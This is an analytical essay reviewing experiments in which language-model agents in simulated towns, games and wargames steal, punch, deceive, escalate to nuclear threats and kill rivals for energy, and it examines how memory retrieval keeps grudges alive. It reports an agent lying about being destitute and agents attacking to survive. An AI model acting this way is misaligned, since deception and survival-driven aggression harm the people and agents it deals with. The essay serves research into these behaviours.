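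The prohibitions were patchier than most accounts suggest. The prompt text in the appendix to Akkil and colleagues' paper forbids only violence and theft, although they and Euronews (2026) both report that all agents were told not to steal, commit arson or violence, deceive or hoard resources. The ban on arson appears in the tool description, and none of the constitution's five original articles mentions any of these crimes. The paper lists deception among the explicit prohibitions in one place but describes it as breaking no explicit rule in another.

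The software did not punish anyone. An agent could file a complaint at the police station, but this only created a record. The victim of a theft and anyone nearby would learn who the thief was, but any further penalty depended on the other agents. They could vote to sanction or remove an offender, but seven of the ten agents had to agree, so an aggressor with three allies could block its own removal.

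### Why the prompts cannot explain the differences

The Claude agents had the same tools, roles and need for Influence, and they committed no crimes. The set-up alone therefore cannot explain why some towns were much more violent than others.

The same characters followed similar instructions in different ways. In the Claude town, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the others voted for it. In the Grok town, Flora denounced "tax evaders" and robbed one. Anchor's task in both towns was to disturb complacency. In the Claude town it proposed requiring all public research claims to be testable, and in the Grok town it punched Blackbox.

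Some models acted on the prompts' invitation to violence and others did not, so the invitation may have been necessary but not sufficient. The comparison doesn't show whether the Grok or Gemini agents would have been violent without these prompts. Akkil and colleagues could test this by rerunning the Grok town with neutral roles, or without punching as a way to gain Influence, but they report no such experiment.

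The prompts weren't identical either, because each one told the agent which model it ran on. A model may have picked up ideas during training about how Grok or Claude is supposed to behave, and acted accordingly. Hiding the model's name would be an easy way to check.

### Why the violent Gemini town survived

All the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died, although both towns had roughly 46 crimes a day. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in fifteen days, and the Grok agents committed 183 in about four.

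Much of the coverage conflates violence with death. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) lists Grok's crimes next to its extinction, as if one had led to the other. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says both Claude and Gemini "maintained order", but this is true of Gemini only if order is measured by the number of survivors.

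Akkil and colleagues' classification of the GPT-5-mini town contradicts their own definitions. They define "collapse" as losing more than half of the agents, and say that crime typically rises sharply beforehand. The GPT-5-mini town had no survivors, but they put it in a different category, "dysfunction without governance", which they define as requiring an intact population.

According to 虎嗅网, the GPT-5-mini agents spent their time discussing plans for cooperation while nobody went out to earn credits.

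Akkil and colleagues don't say how the Grok agents died. Votes are very unlikely to have killed all of them, because the town had only ten proposals in total and every one would have had to remove an agent. Most or all of the agents must therefore have run out of energy.

Theft alone is unlikely to explain the deaths, because the thief can use the stolen credits to recharge. Fire can keep agents out of their homes, but six fires of four hours each would not have shut ten agents out for long. The Gemini town had 111 fires, by Verdict's count, and nobody there died.

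The best clue to why agents died in the Grok town is an example of deception given by Akkil and colleagues. An agent named Mira told others that it was at zero energy, dying and in need of one credit, when it had about 15. It never recharged. Akkil and colleagues count this as a lie about being poor. But if Mira's energy really was nearly gone, it died with plenty of money to save itself, much as the GPT-5-mini agents died of neglect. Fighting may still have contributed to the deaths in the Grok town, for example by distracting agents from recharging or making them less willing to vote one another grants.

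The full log of tool calls could settle the question. Akkil and colleagues write that they have released the logs, but in June 2026 the project's GitHub page still listed the tool-call data as "coming soon".

The deaths in the mixed town seem to have had several causes. Mira died by vote. Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, an investment newsletter, reports that three agents ran out of energy on Day 4 after a change in economic policy, and that Mira called this a "successful purge". The newsletter is a weak source and gets the number of agents per model wrong. If it is right about the deaths, the policy change did more harm that day than any physical attack.

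Deaths also affect the crime count, because dead agents can't commit crimes. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. The announcement by Akkil and colleagues links the plateau to the deaths of seven agents, which is a simpler explanation.

### One published run per town

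Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times but published figures from only one representative run of each. They report that the numbers varied between runs but the broad outcome stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the Grok town turned violent only because of one chance act of violence at the start. But without figures from the other runs, nobody outside the company can tell how much the crime totals varied, or whether Grok's drop from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent would happen again.

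The researchers explicitly make no causal claims about the models and no statistical claims about their ranking. All five towns used the same ten characters, so the study can't separate the effects of the roles from those of the town itself. It also doesn't show whether deployed agents would behave like this. In an independent re-implementation, discussed in the section on rules and punishment, a single agent committed most of the crimes.

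Running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, so Akkil and colleagues mostly used cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models instead of the companies' best ones. They ran a version of Grok without reasoning, so it did not work through a problem before answering. That could matter in a town where agents return a punch within a minute.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the results. The company concludes in its announcement that AI agents need formally verified safety systems, meaning safeguards mathematically proven to work as specified. Gizmodo points out that the company sells such systems.

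A second season could answer some of these questions. In June 2026, Akkil and colleagues listed it as coming soon, with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.2, and another mixed town. A search in early December found no results from it. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026), published on 21 November, still covered only the first season.

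## What makes an agent strike first?

Every chain of retaliation starts with a hostile act that was not a response to another. The log from the Grok town does not show why Blackbox and Anchor started fighting, and both had roles that invited confrontation. Other experiments come closer to testing one motive at a time: fear of an attack, a threat to the agent's group, or scarcity.

### Fear of being attacked

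In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe. The neighbours can't tell whether a new army is for defence or attack, so they arm too, and every state may end up in more danger even though none wanted a conflict. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that expects to be attacked then gains by striking first.

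Fear of being attacked can be enough to make an agent strike first. Suppose two agents each score 4 points if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. An agent that trusts the other not to attack has no reason to attack either. But if it believes the other will attack with probability *q*, it scores 4(1 − *q*) on average by holding back and 3(1 − *q*) + *q* by attacking. Attacking is better once *q* exceeds one half. The other agent can make the same calculation, so each may attack only because it expects the other to attack out of fear.

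Chupilkin's game, in which agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, adds an incentive to attack. The prompt gives no point values, but it ranks attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. This is the order of the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent might attack to get the best outcome even if it were sure the other would not attack. Any attack ends the game. Games without an attack stopped after ten periods, but in the basic version agents were told only that the number of periods was unknown.

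Chupilkin ran 20 games of the basic version and 20 of each of three variations with each of four models. One variation added a third agent, another announced that the game would last exactly ten periods, and the third let the agents message each other. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models follow from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

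| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known final period | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

In one basic game, GPT-5 justified its attack by saying that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". That is true, but attacking can earn fewer points over a long game. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that each peaceful period has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another and that a peaceful start leads to lasting peace. Against a peaceful opponent, holding back is then worth 30 points and attacking is worth 5. Under these assumptions, an agent should attack only if it is more than 96 per cent sure that the other will. But the prompt doesn't specify whether points add up over the periods, so the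 models may have treated the whole game as a single choice.

Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private notes by their wording. In 28 per cent of the notes from the basic game, the agent gave a precautionary reason. This is weak evidence that fear caused the wars. Nearly all the wars began in the first period, so the games with wars produced only about 106 of the roughly 666 notes. At least 80 of the precautionary notes must have come from games that stayed peaceful.

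### Deadlines, extra players and messages

Once the agents knew which period was the last, every game ended in war, even with Claude Sonnet. Many agents reasoned backwards from period ten. There is no future cooperation to protect in that period, so both agents should attack. They then have no cooperation to protect in period nine either, and so on back to the start. Of the 80 games, 60 ended in the first period.

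The argument depends on the exact payoffs, because an attack ends this game. In period nine, an agent with a peaceful opponent gets 5 points if it attacks. If it waits, it gets 3 points and then 1 more in period ten, when both agents attack, for a total of 4, so attacking is better. If attacking a peaceful opponent earned only 3.5 points, waiting would be better, even though the prompt's ranking of the payoffs would be the same.

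Deadlines were also associated with more aggression in the 21 simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), though the aggression often came late. Three models played the leaders of rival powers and chose their moves simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each move on a scale that reached 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games and 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) in games with a deadline. Half of the 12 deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

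Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the scenarios' stories may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times a random accident built into the simulation had replaced the model's less extreme choice.

In Chupilkin's experiment, adding a third agent raised the share of games ending in war by 16.3 percentage points. Some increase is expected, because one attack is enough to start a war and three agents have more chances to launch one. If every agent chose independently and was as aggressive as in the basic game, the share would rise from 65 to about 71 per cent. Agents seem to have become more aggressive in groups of three, which would explain the other ten points. Most of that increase comes from Claude Sonnet.

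When agents could send messages, the share of games with a war fell by 22.5 percentage points. Chupilkin attributes this to what the agents wrote, such as promises of restraint and a proposed rule that agents announce attacks one period ahead. But the agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second period, and the difference had already appeared in the first, when war broke out in 51 of the 80 basic games and 33 of the 80 games with messages. Each version had only one more war after that. The prospect of talking may have made the agents more peaceful, or the mention of messages may have made the game seem friendlier.

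### Threat to a group

An agent may also strike first because it believes another group threatens its own. Abdurahman and colleagues tested this in their town of 25 agents, which they split into two groups at random, so the groups had no history of conflict. The planted statements described either a material threat to safety and resources or a symbolic threat to values and traditions. The agents received one kind, both or neither. The researchers ran each of the four conditions ten times, and each run lasted three simulated days.

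A second language model labelled each action as hostile to the other group or not. Hostile actions included nonviolent ones, such as when an agent interrupted a discussion to denounce the other group and shout about plans to dismantle it. Abdurahman and colleagues also measured hateful language in conversations and asked temporary copies of the agents about their attitudes, so that the questions would not affect the town.

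Material threat increased hostile acts more than symbolic threat did, with regression coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16. If the regression codes each threat as present or absent, material threat raised the hourly rate of hostile acts by about 39 per cent and symbolic threat raised it by about 17 per cent. The two together raised it by about 40 per cent, so symbolic threat added almost nothing once agents believed they were in physical or material danger. Symbolic threat acted mainly by making agents favour their own group, while material threat also had a direct effect. Hateful language rose under both threats but did not predict later hostile acts.

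The comparison may exaggerate the effect of a threat on an otherwise neutral agent. In the condition without threats, the inserted statements denied that the agents felt threatened. Some of the difference could come from those denials calming the agents.

Abdurahman and colleagues also tested the threats by changing the model's internal activity directly. For each kind of threat, they found the pattern of activity that separated the threat statements from the denials, then added it while the model responded to new encounters between the groups. Both patterns increased hostility modestly, by 0.55 standard deviations for material threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat. Symbolic threat had, if anything, the larger effect here, so the ranking from the town may not hold in other settings.

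Friendly contact between the groups predicted less hostility in the following hour. But the agents chose whether to make this contact, and those who did may already have been less hostile. In further simulations with one group of 20 agents and one of five, the larger group committed most of the hostile acts, especially when the groups lived apart.

All of these results come from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Abdurahman and colleagues chose it because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to act out hostility or suppressed it completely in preliminary tests. The experiment can show how the responses of a model that acts out hostility differ between kinds of threat, but not how often agents in general would respond with violence.

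A threat to national survival had a less consistent effect in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models. The models chose a response to each of 76 crises, sometimes after reading that the crisis endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This added text raised the share of responses that threatened or used nuclear weapons by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

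The two statements always appeared together, so the models may have responded to the suggestion of a strike rather than to the danger. The country they were advising made a bigger difference. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

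### Scarcity

Agents can exhaust a shared resource without violence, as in the fishery, but scarcity can also give them a reason to attack. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar to survive. In the adapted version, moving uses 2 units of energy, staying in place uses 1, and finding food adds 50. Agents die when their energy runs out. They can share energy or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

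In the test of extreme scarcity, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the map. Killing the other agent could prolong the attacker's life by at most 20 steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83 per cent of trials.

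These percentages come from very few trials, probably six per model, since they are all multiples of one sixth and the reported standard deviations fit that number. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials. Not every attack was a first strike, because one attacker wrote that the other agent had already attacked it.

GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent when the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." With six trials per version, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami see the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks without the sentence reflected a genuine survival instinct. The sentence also stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often as before.

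In a separate simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o attacked only occasionally and shared often. Abundance may explain this, but the two set-ups also differed in the number of agents and in whether agents could realistically reproduce.

Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* by varying the amount of sugar on the map while keeping the rules otherwise the same. Each run started with 50 agents using GPT-4o-mini. Attacks made up 4 to 5 per cent of decisions when sugar was scarce and 2 to 3 per cent when it was plentiful.

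Moroni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents would spare their relatives. Each agent carried a number between −1 and 1, which its offspring inherited with a small random change. The prompt stated that a larger difference between two agents' numbers made them more likely to attack each other. Even so, this difference explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in attack decisions.

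Relative wealth mattered more. The agent with more sugar usually won a fight, and the loser died. Agents attacked in 2.6 per cent of opportunities when they were more than 100 units ahead of a neighbour, compared with 0.8 per cent when slightly behind. They couldn't see how much sugar the neighbour had, but knowing their own reserves gave them a rough idea of their chances.

The prompt may have made the agents more violent in general. GPT-4o-mini never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's trials, even with no food on the map, and the prompt in those trials did not include anything about who was likely to attack whom.

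Hunger did not appear to make agents more aggressive in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026). Sixteen agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, used up a fixed amount of food every turn. Attacks made up about 12 or 13 per cent of all actions in the two runs where that amount was 2 units, and 9 per cent in a run where it was 7. The number of attacks fell much more, from 76 and 85 to 19, but the 7-unit run lasted only 20 turns instead of 60 because the agents died so quickly. Most food levels were tested in only one run, so the lower share of attacks could be chance.

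### Wargames and simple precautions

Concern about first strikes by language models grew after a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. Eight agents led fictional countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only one without training on human feedback, escalated most. Those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes similar findings by Xu and colleagues (2025) for 12 newer models, including some that reason before they answer.

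Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the wargame with a small Mistral model. They tried some simple changes, including adding short instructions to the prompt and lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 points for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

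| Version | Average score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Private reflection on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely words even more likely. If a peaceful word is nine times as likely as a violent one at temperature 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5. A model that leans towards violence would become more violent for the same reason. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the crises but chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

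The best prompt told agents to write about how to de-escalate before they acted, which was close to instructing them to de-escalate. Even then, the average escalation score reached 6.5 on the final day, compared with 11.1 for the original version. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so some of the restraint may have set those goals back.

### Preventing the first strike or the response

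Forgiveness has no effect until someone has attacked. If the game has no known end, the threat of retaliation can deter an agent that would attack for gain. It is less useful against an agent that would attack out of fear, because that agent may see the threat as another sign that an attack is coming.

Threats rarely made the other side back down in Payne's simulated crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included threats as well as attacks, and after 18 per cent of moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Accidents added to the danger, as mistakes do in tit-for-tat, because the opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks.

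As long as the branching number *b* is below one, *F* first strikes lead on average to *F*/(1 − *b*) hostile acts in total. If *b* is 0.9, preventing half of the first strikes halves that total, and so does lowering *b* to 0.8.

If *b* is above one, preventing some first strikes only makes it less likely that a growing chain starts. In the earlier example of a ten-agent town, about one chain in five would keep growing. Ten independent first strikes would then start at least one such chain 89 per cent of the time, and cutting them to five would lower that to 67 per cent.

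## Does memory keep conflicts going, and does forgetting end them?

A tit-for-tat player responds to a defection only on its next move, because the strategy depends only on the previous round. An agent with a stored memory can respond to the same injury many times, because its prompt can include the record whenever the offender appears. If the agent retaliates, both sides also store the retaliation, so when they next meet, their prompts can include two hostile acts instead of one.

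*LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested whether mentioning a past harm changes a model's decision when the situation is otherwise the same. Six models chose moves in Ludo, a board game in which players can capture each other's pieces. Some prompts added that an opponent had recently captured one of the model's pieces, although the board was unchanged. With this addition, Qwen-Plus changed its move 33 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-Chat 20 per cent, while the other four models changed theirs at most 6 per cent of the time. These figures count any change of move, including those unrelated to revenge.

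### How an old insult gets back into the prompt

Smallville's program decides which records to retrieve by giving each one a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is the model's rating of the record from 1 to 10. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the present situation. The program rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across all of the agent's records and weights the three equally.

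A week-old insult that has never been retrieved has a raw recency of 0.995^168, or 0.43, because a week has 168 hours. This value halves about every six days. The table places the insult in a town that has run for two weeks, with importance ratings that span the whole scale. The relevance figures are invented.

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult from a week ago, never retrieved | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
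| The same insult, retrieved an hour ago | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 2.67 |
| Small talk from an hour ago | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.60 |

The week-old insult ranks above the recent small talk, and would do so even if its recency score were zero. Its importance rating never changes, so the insult is still rated 8 even if the two agents later make peace.

Retrieving a memory also resets its recency. If the victim meets the offender every day and the program retrieves the insult each time, its raw recency never falls below 0.89. The insult fades only if the two stay apart, when it matters least. Other software works similarly. LangChain, a tool for building agents, has a *Time-weighted vector store retriever* in which frequently accessed items remain "fresh", according to its documentation. Mem0, a company that sells memory systems for agents, also boosts recently accessed memories.

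Fights may even make agents form grudges faster. A Smallville agent reflects once the importance ratings of its recent records add up to 150. That takes 75 events rated 2 but only 19 rated 8, so an agent in an ongoing fight would draw general conclusions about its opponent much sooner.

### Longer histories in repeated games

Liu and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other in games of up to 500 rounds, with history lengths of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Every agent wrote out its reasoning before it moved. They prompted each agent to maximise its long-run total and told it there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, so it had good reason to cooperate.

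The seven models were all small or mid-sized, with downloadable weights. Each played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one point into a pot, which grows by half and is shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and claiming 5 counts as cooperating. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 points extra and the other loses 2. In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays 10 points each and mutual defection 4, but only one of the two roles gains by defecting against a cooperator.

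The table gives the cooperation rate in per cent with a history of two rounds and then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
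| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as harmed by longer histories and the other ten as immune. The size of the harm varied widely. In the trust game, Mistral's cooperation rate fell by only three percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 85. The best-known result, GPT-OSS-20B's drop from 92.1 to 20.6 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, is an exception for that game, where five of the seven models cooperated almost every time. Most of that drop appeared with far fewer than 80 rounds of history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 84.9 per cent of the time with three rounds, but only 36.2 per cent with five.

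Agents with no history usually did badly too. In the public goods game, six of the seven models contributed at most 11 per cent of the time. An agent that sees no history can't reward cooperation or punish defection. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that such an agent can use only unconditional strategies.

### Why a longer record can do more harm

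A longer history keeps each defection visible for longer. Suppose two players each defect by accident in 1 per cent of rounds. A two-round history then contains at least one defection about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an 80-round history. An agent that defects whenever it can see a defection would hardly ever cooperate if it saw the longer history.

This also raises the branching number *b*. If a visible defection has a 2 per cent chance of provoking a new one in each round, it causes an average of 0.04 further defections over two rounds of visibility and 1.6 over 80. The 2 per cent is invented, but the example shows that *b* can exceed one even when the agents are no more aggressive in any single round.

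Memory need not keep conflicts going. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up some payoff so that the other player gains a larger one. They looked for strategies that cooperate fully with each other and leave no opponent anything to gain by defecting. A player who counts the other's defections over the last *n* rounds can achieve this by lowering its chance of cooperating a little for each one. The necessary reduction per defection is the payoff a cooperator gives up divided by the payoff the other player gains, divided again by *n*.

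If the benefit is twice the cost, each remembered defection has to lower the chance of cooperating by 50 percentage points with a one-round memory, but by only 0.6 points with an 80-round memory. In both cases, a defection leads to half a further defection on average while it stays visible, so *b* is 0.5 however long the memory is. A long memory becomes dangerous when an agent reacts to each old defection as strongly as if it were the only one.

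### What causes the decline?

Liu and colleagues ran four tests to find out why cooperation fell. In the first, agents in the trust game still saw a record of 80 rounds, but only the last two were real. The other 78 were invented and showed both players cooperating. The table compares these agents' cooperation rates, in per cent, with those of agents that saw an ordinary history.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
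|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 51 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 29 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 51 | 97 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2 | 45 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 38 | 45 |

The length of the prompt therefore can't explain the decline. The invented record also led to more cooperation than the two-round history in all five models, even though both left out the old defections. A long friendly record therefore seems to encourage cooperation, much as a long hostile one discourages it. The benefit shrank quickly as real rounds returned. With 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 12 per cent of the time.

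The next test paired agents with different memory lengths. In the trust game, agents that saw two rounds of history cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points more than partners that saw 80, depending on the model. But the short-memory agent always played as player 1, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the role may explain some of the gap.

The public goods game doesn't have this problem, because all three players have the same payoffs. When one short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent played with two long-memory ones, it contributed 37.7 per cent of the time and they contributed 5 per cent. These rates imply that it earned about 0.86 points per round and each partner earned 1.19. It would have earned 1 point in a group where nobody contributed. The gap in contribution rates was similar but smaller for Mistral, only five percentage points for Gemma, and practically zero for the two Llama models.

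Liu and colleagues conclude that even one long-memory agent can spread distrust through a group, but in their Llama-4-Scout results, groups with one or two long-memory members cooperated more (89 and 90 per cent) than groups with none (83 per cent). Groups made up entirely of long-memory agents, however, cooperated only 46 per cent of the time.

The third test removed the written reasoning, so agents gave only their move. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 6.9 to 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues highlight the game where each model benefited most, but across all 28 combinations, cooperation rose in 17, stayed the same in seven and fell in four. In the public goods game, Gemma's cooperation fell from 53 per cent to zero. Cooperation mostly stayed low for the two GPT-OSS models, perhaps because they are trained to reason before they answer and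 may have kept doing so without showing it.

In the last test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, or trained it further, on 1,751 selected pieces of reasoning from the public goods game that focused on future rounds rather than past ones. Afterwards, with 80 rounds of history, the model cooperated at least 99.9 per cent of the time in three games and 95.9 per cent in the traveller's dilemma, up from 16.6 per cent before the training.

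This result is hard to interpret because 98 per cent of the forward-looking examples Liu and colleagues examined ended in cooperation. The training may have taught Mistral to cooperate regardless of the history. The fine-tuned agents also played only against copies of themselves, so a model that cooperates with everyone would score perfectly even though it would lose every round against a defector.

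The agents' wording also changed, though this is weaker evidence. With longer histories, they used cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" less often, but did not use words such as "betray" and "risk" more often. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the cooperative words became 57 per cent less frequent. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models consider future cooperation less, rather than becoming more vengeful. But agents have less cooperation to write about when defection is common, so the change in wording may be a result of the decline in cooperation.

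### Were the ten unharmed settings really immune?

In seven of the ten settings that Liu and colleagues call immune, agents made the cooperative choice at least 99.8 per cent of the time at every history length of two rounds or more. Their records therefore contained almost no defections, so the result doesn't show whether these agents would forgive one.

Qwen2.5-Coder is a better test because its agents did occasionally defect in the public goods game, and cooperation still stayed above 97 per cent. One agent with an 80-round history noted that some players had deviated, decided that most had cooperated most of the time, and contributed again. This is close to the proportional response Glynatsi and colleagues describe.

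Liu and colleagues also gave models invented histories of the traveller's dilemma that mixed defection with cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3 per cent of the time with the mixed history and 42 per cent with a purely cooperative one. The two Llama models cooperated about 100 per cent of the time with both. But the mixture followed the proportions of moves in actual play. If those proportions came from the Llama models' own games, their mixed history contained hardly any defections. A stronger test would be to insert the same few defections into every model's history and see which models recover.

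### Agents that can walk away

A second study, *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), found harm from a much shorter memory. It placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on a flat square map. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and where to move. It played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within a certain distance, and closer neighbours counted for more. Each agent could see its most recent interactions with each neighbour, from none to the last three. The table shows the average share of agents that cooperated.

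| Remembered interactions | With assigned personalities | Without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Without memory, the agents gathered in large cooperative clusters. When they remembered one interaction and had assigned personalities, clusters repeatedly formed and fell apart. When they remembered three interactions, most ended up alone or nearly alone and defected. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5.

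This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that agents without memory mostly defect and that one or two rounds of history usually help. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies define "no memory". In the games, an agent without history knows nothing about how the other player behaves. On the map, it still sees whether each neighbour is currently cooperating and can move away from a defector, which is enough for cooperators to find one another. Having no memory on the map is therefore closer to having one round of history in the games.

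The agents on the map also had more defections to remember than those in the games. Half of them started as defectors, and in every step the program reversed each agent's choice with a probability of 3 per cent. An agent with 17.6 neighbours would see about one accidental reversal every two steps, and in a cooperative cluster nearly all of these would be defections. Because it remembered three interactions per neighbour, its prompt would usually contain one or two of these accidental defections. The games had no added mistakes, so a pair of cooperative agents could build up a record without defections.

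Assigned personalities made the problem worse. The first remembered interaction lowered cooperation by 64 percentage points when agents had personalities and by 13 when they didn't, though there were only three runs per memory length without personalities, compared with ten with them. Each agent's personality consisted of random scores for five traits, and agents with low agreeableness scores defected more. The prompt asked agents to explain their choices in terms of their personality, which may have exaggerated these differences.

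Hishiki and colleagues also scored the tone of sentences in which agents mentioned the past, on a scale from −1 to +1. The score fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 when agents remembered three interactions. This decline with longer memory was already visible in the first 30 steps, and they take this as evidence that the model has a built-in tendency to read memory negatively. But half the agents started as defectors, so a longer memory held more bad experiences from the beginning.

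The two studies are consistent if memory mainly amplifies what has already happened. An agent can use a short record to judge whom to trust. A longer history gives it more reasons to retaliate when defections are common, and more reasons to keep cooperating when they are rare. Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel (2012), in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, describe a similar problem in earlier models without language, where simulated societies cooperate more when their members remember very little.

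People also seem to do best with a short record. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. The software showed each student up to four of their previous rounds with the current partner. Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent when students saw no history, peaked at about 60 per cent when they saw two rounds, and was significantly lower when they saw four. Students reacted more strongly to past defections than to past cooperation, but a longer unbroken record of cooperation made them less likely to betray a partner. No student saw more than four past rounds with a partner, so the experiment can't show what people would do with 80.

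### Four ways to forget

Designers can limit an agent's memory in several ways, and they would treat an old injury differently.

| Method | What happens to an old injury | Tested in conflicts between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Disappears after a set number of rounds | Yes, in repeated games and on the map |
| Gradual decay | Becomes less likely to reach the prompt | No test found |
| Summary | Survives as part of a general description | No test found |
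| Selective deletion | Disappears if a rule marks it as outdated or harmful | No test found |

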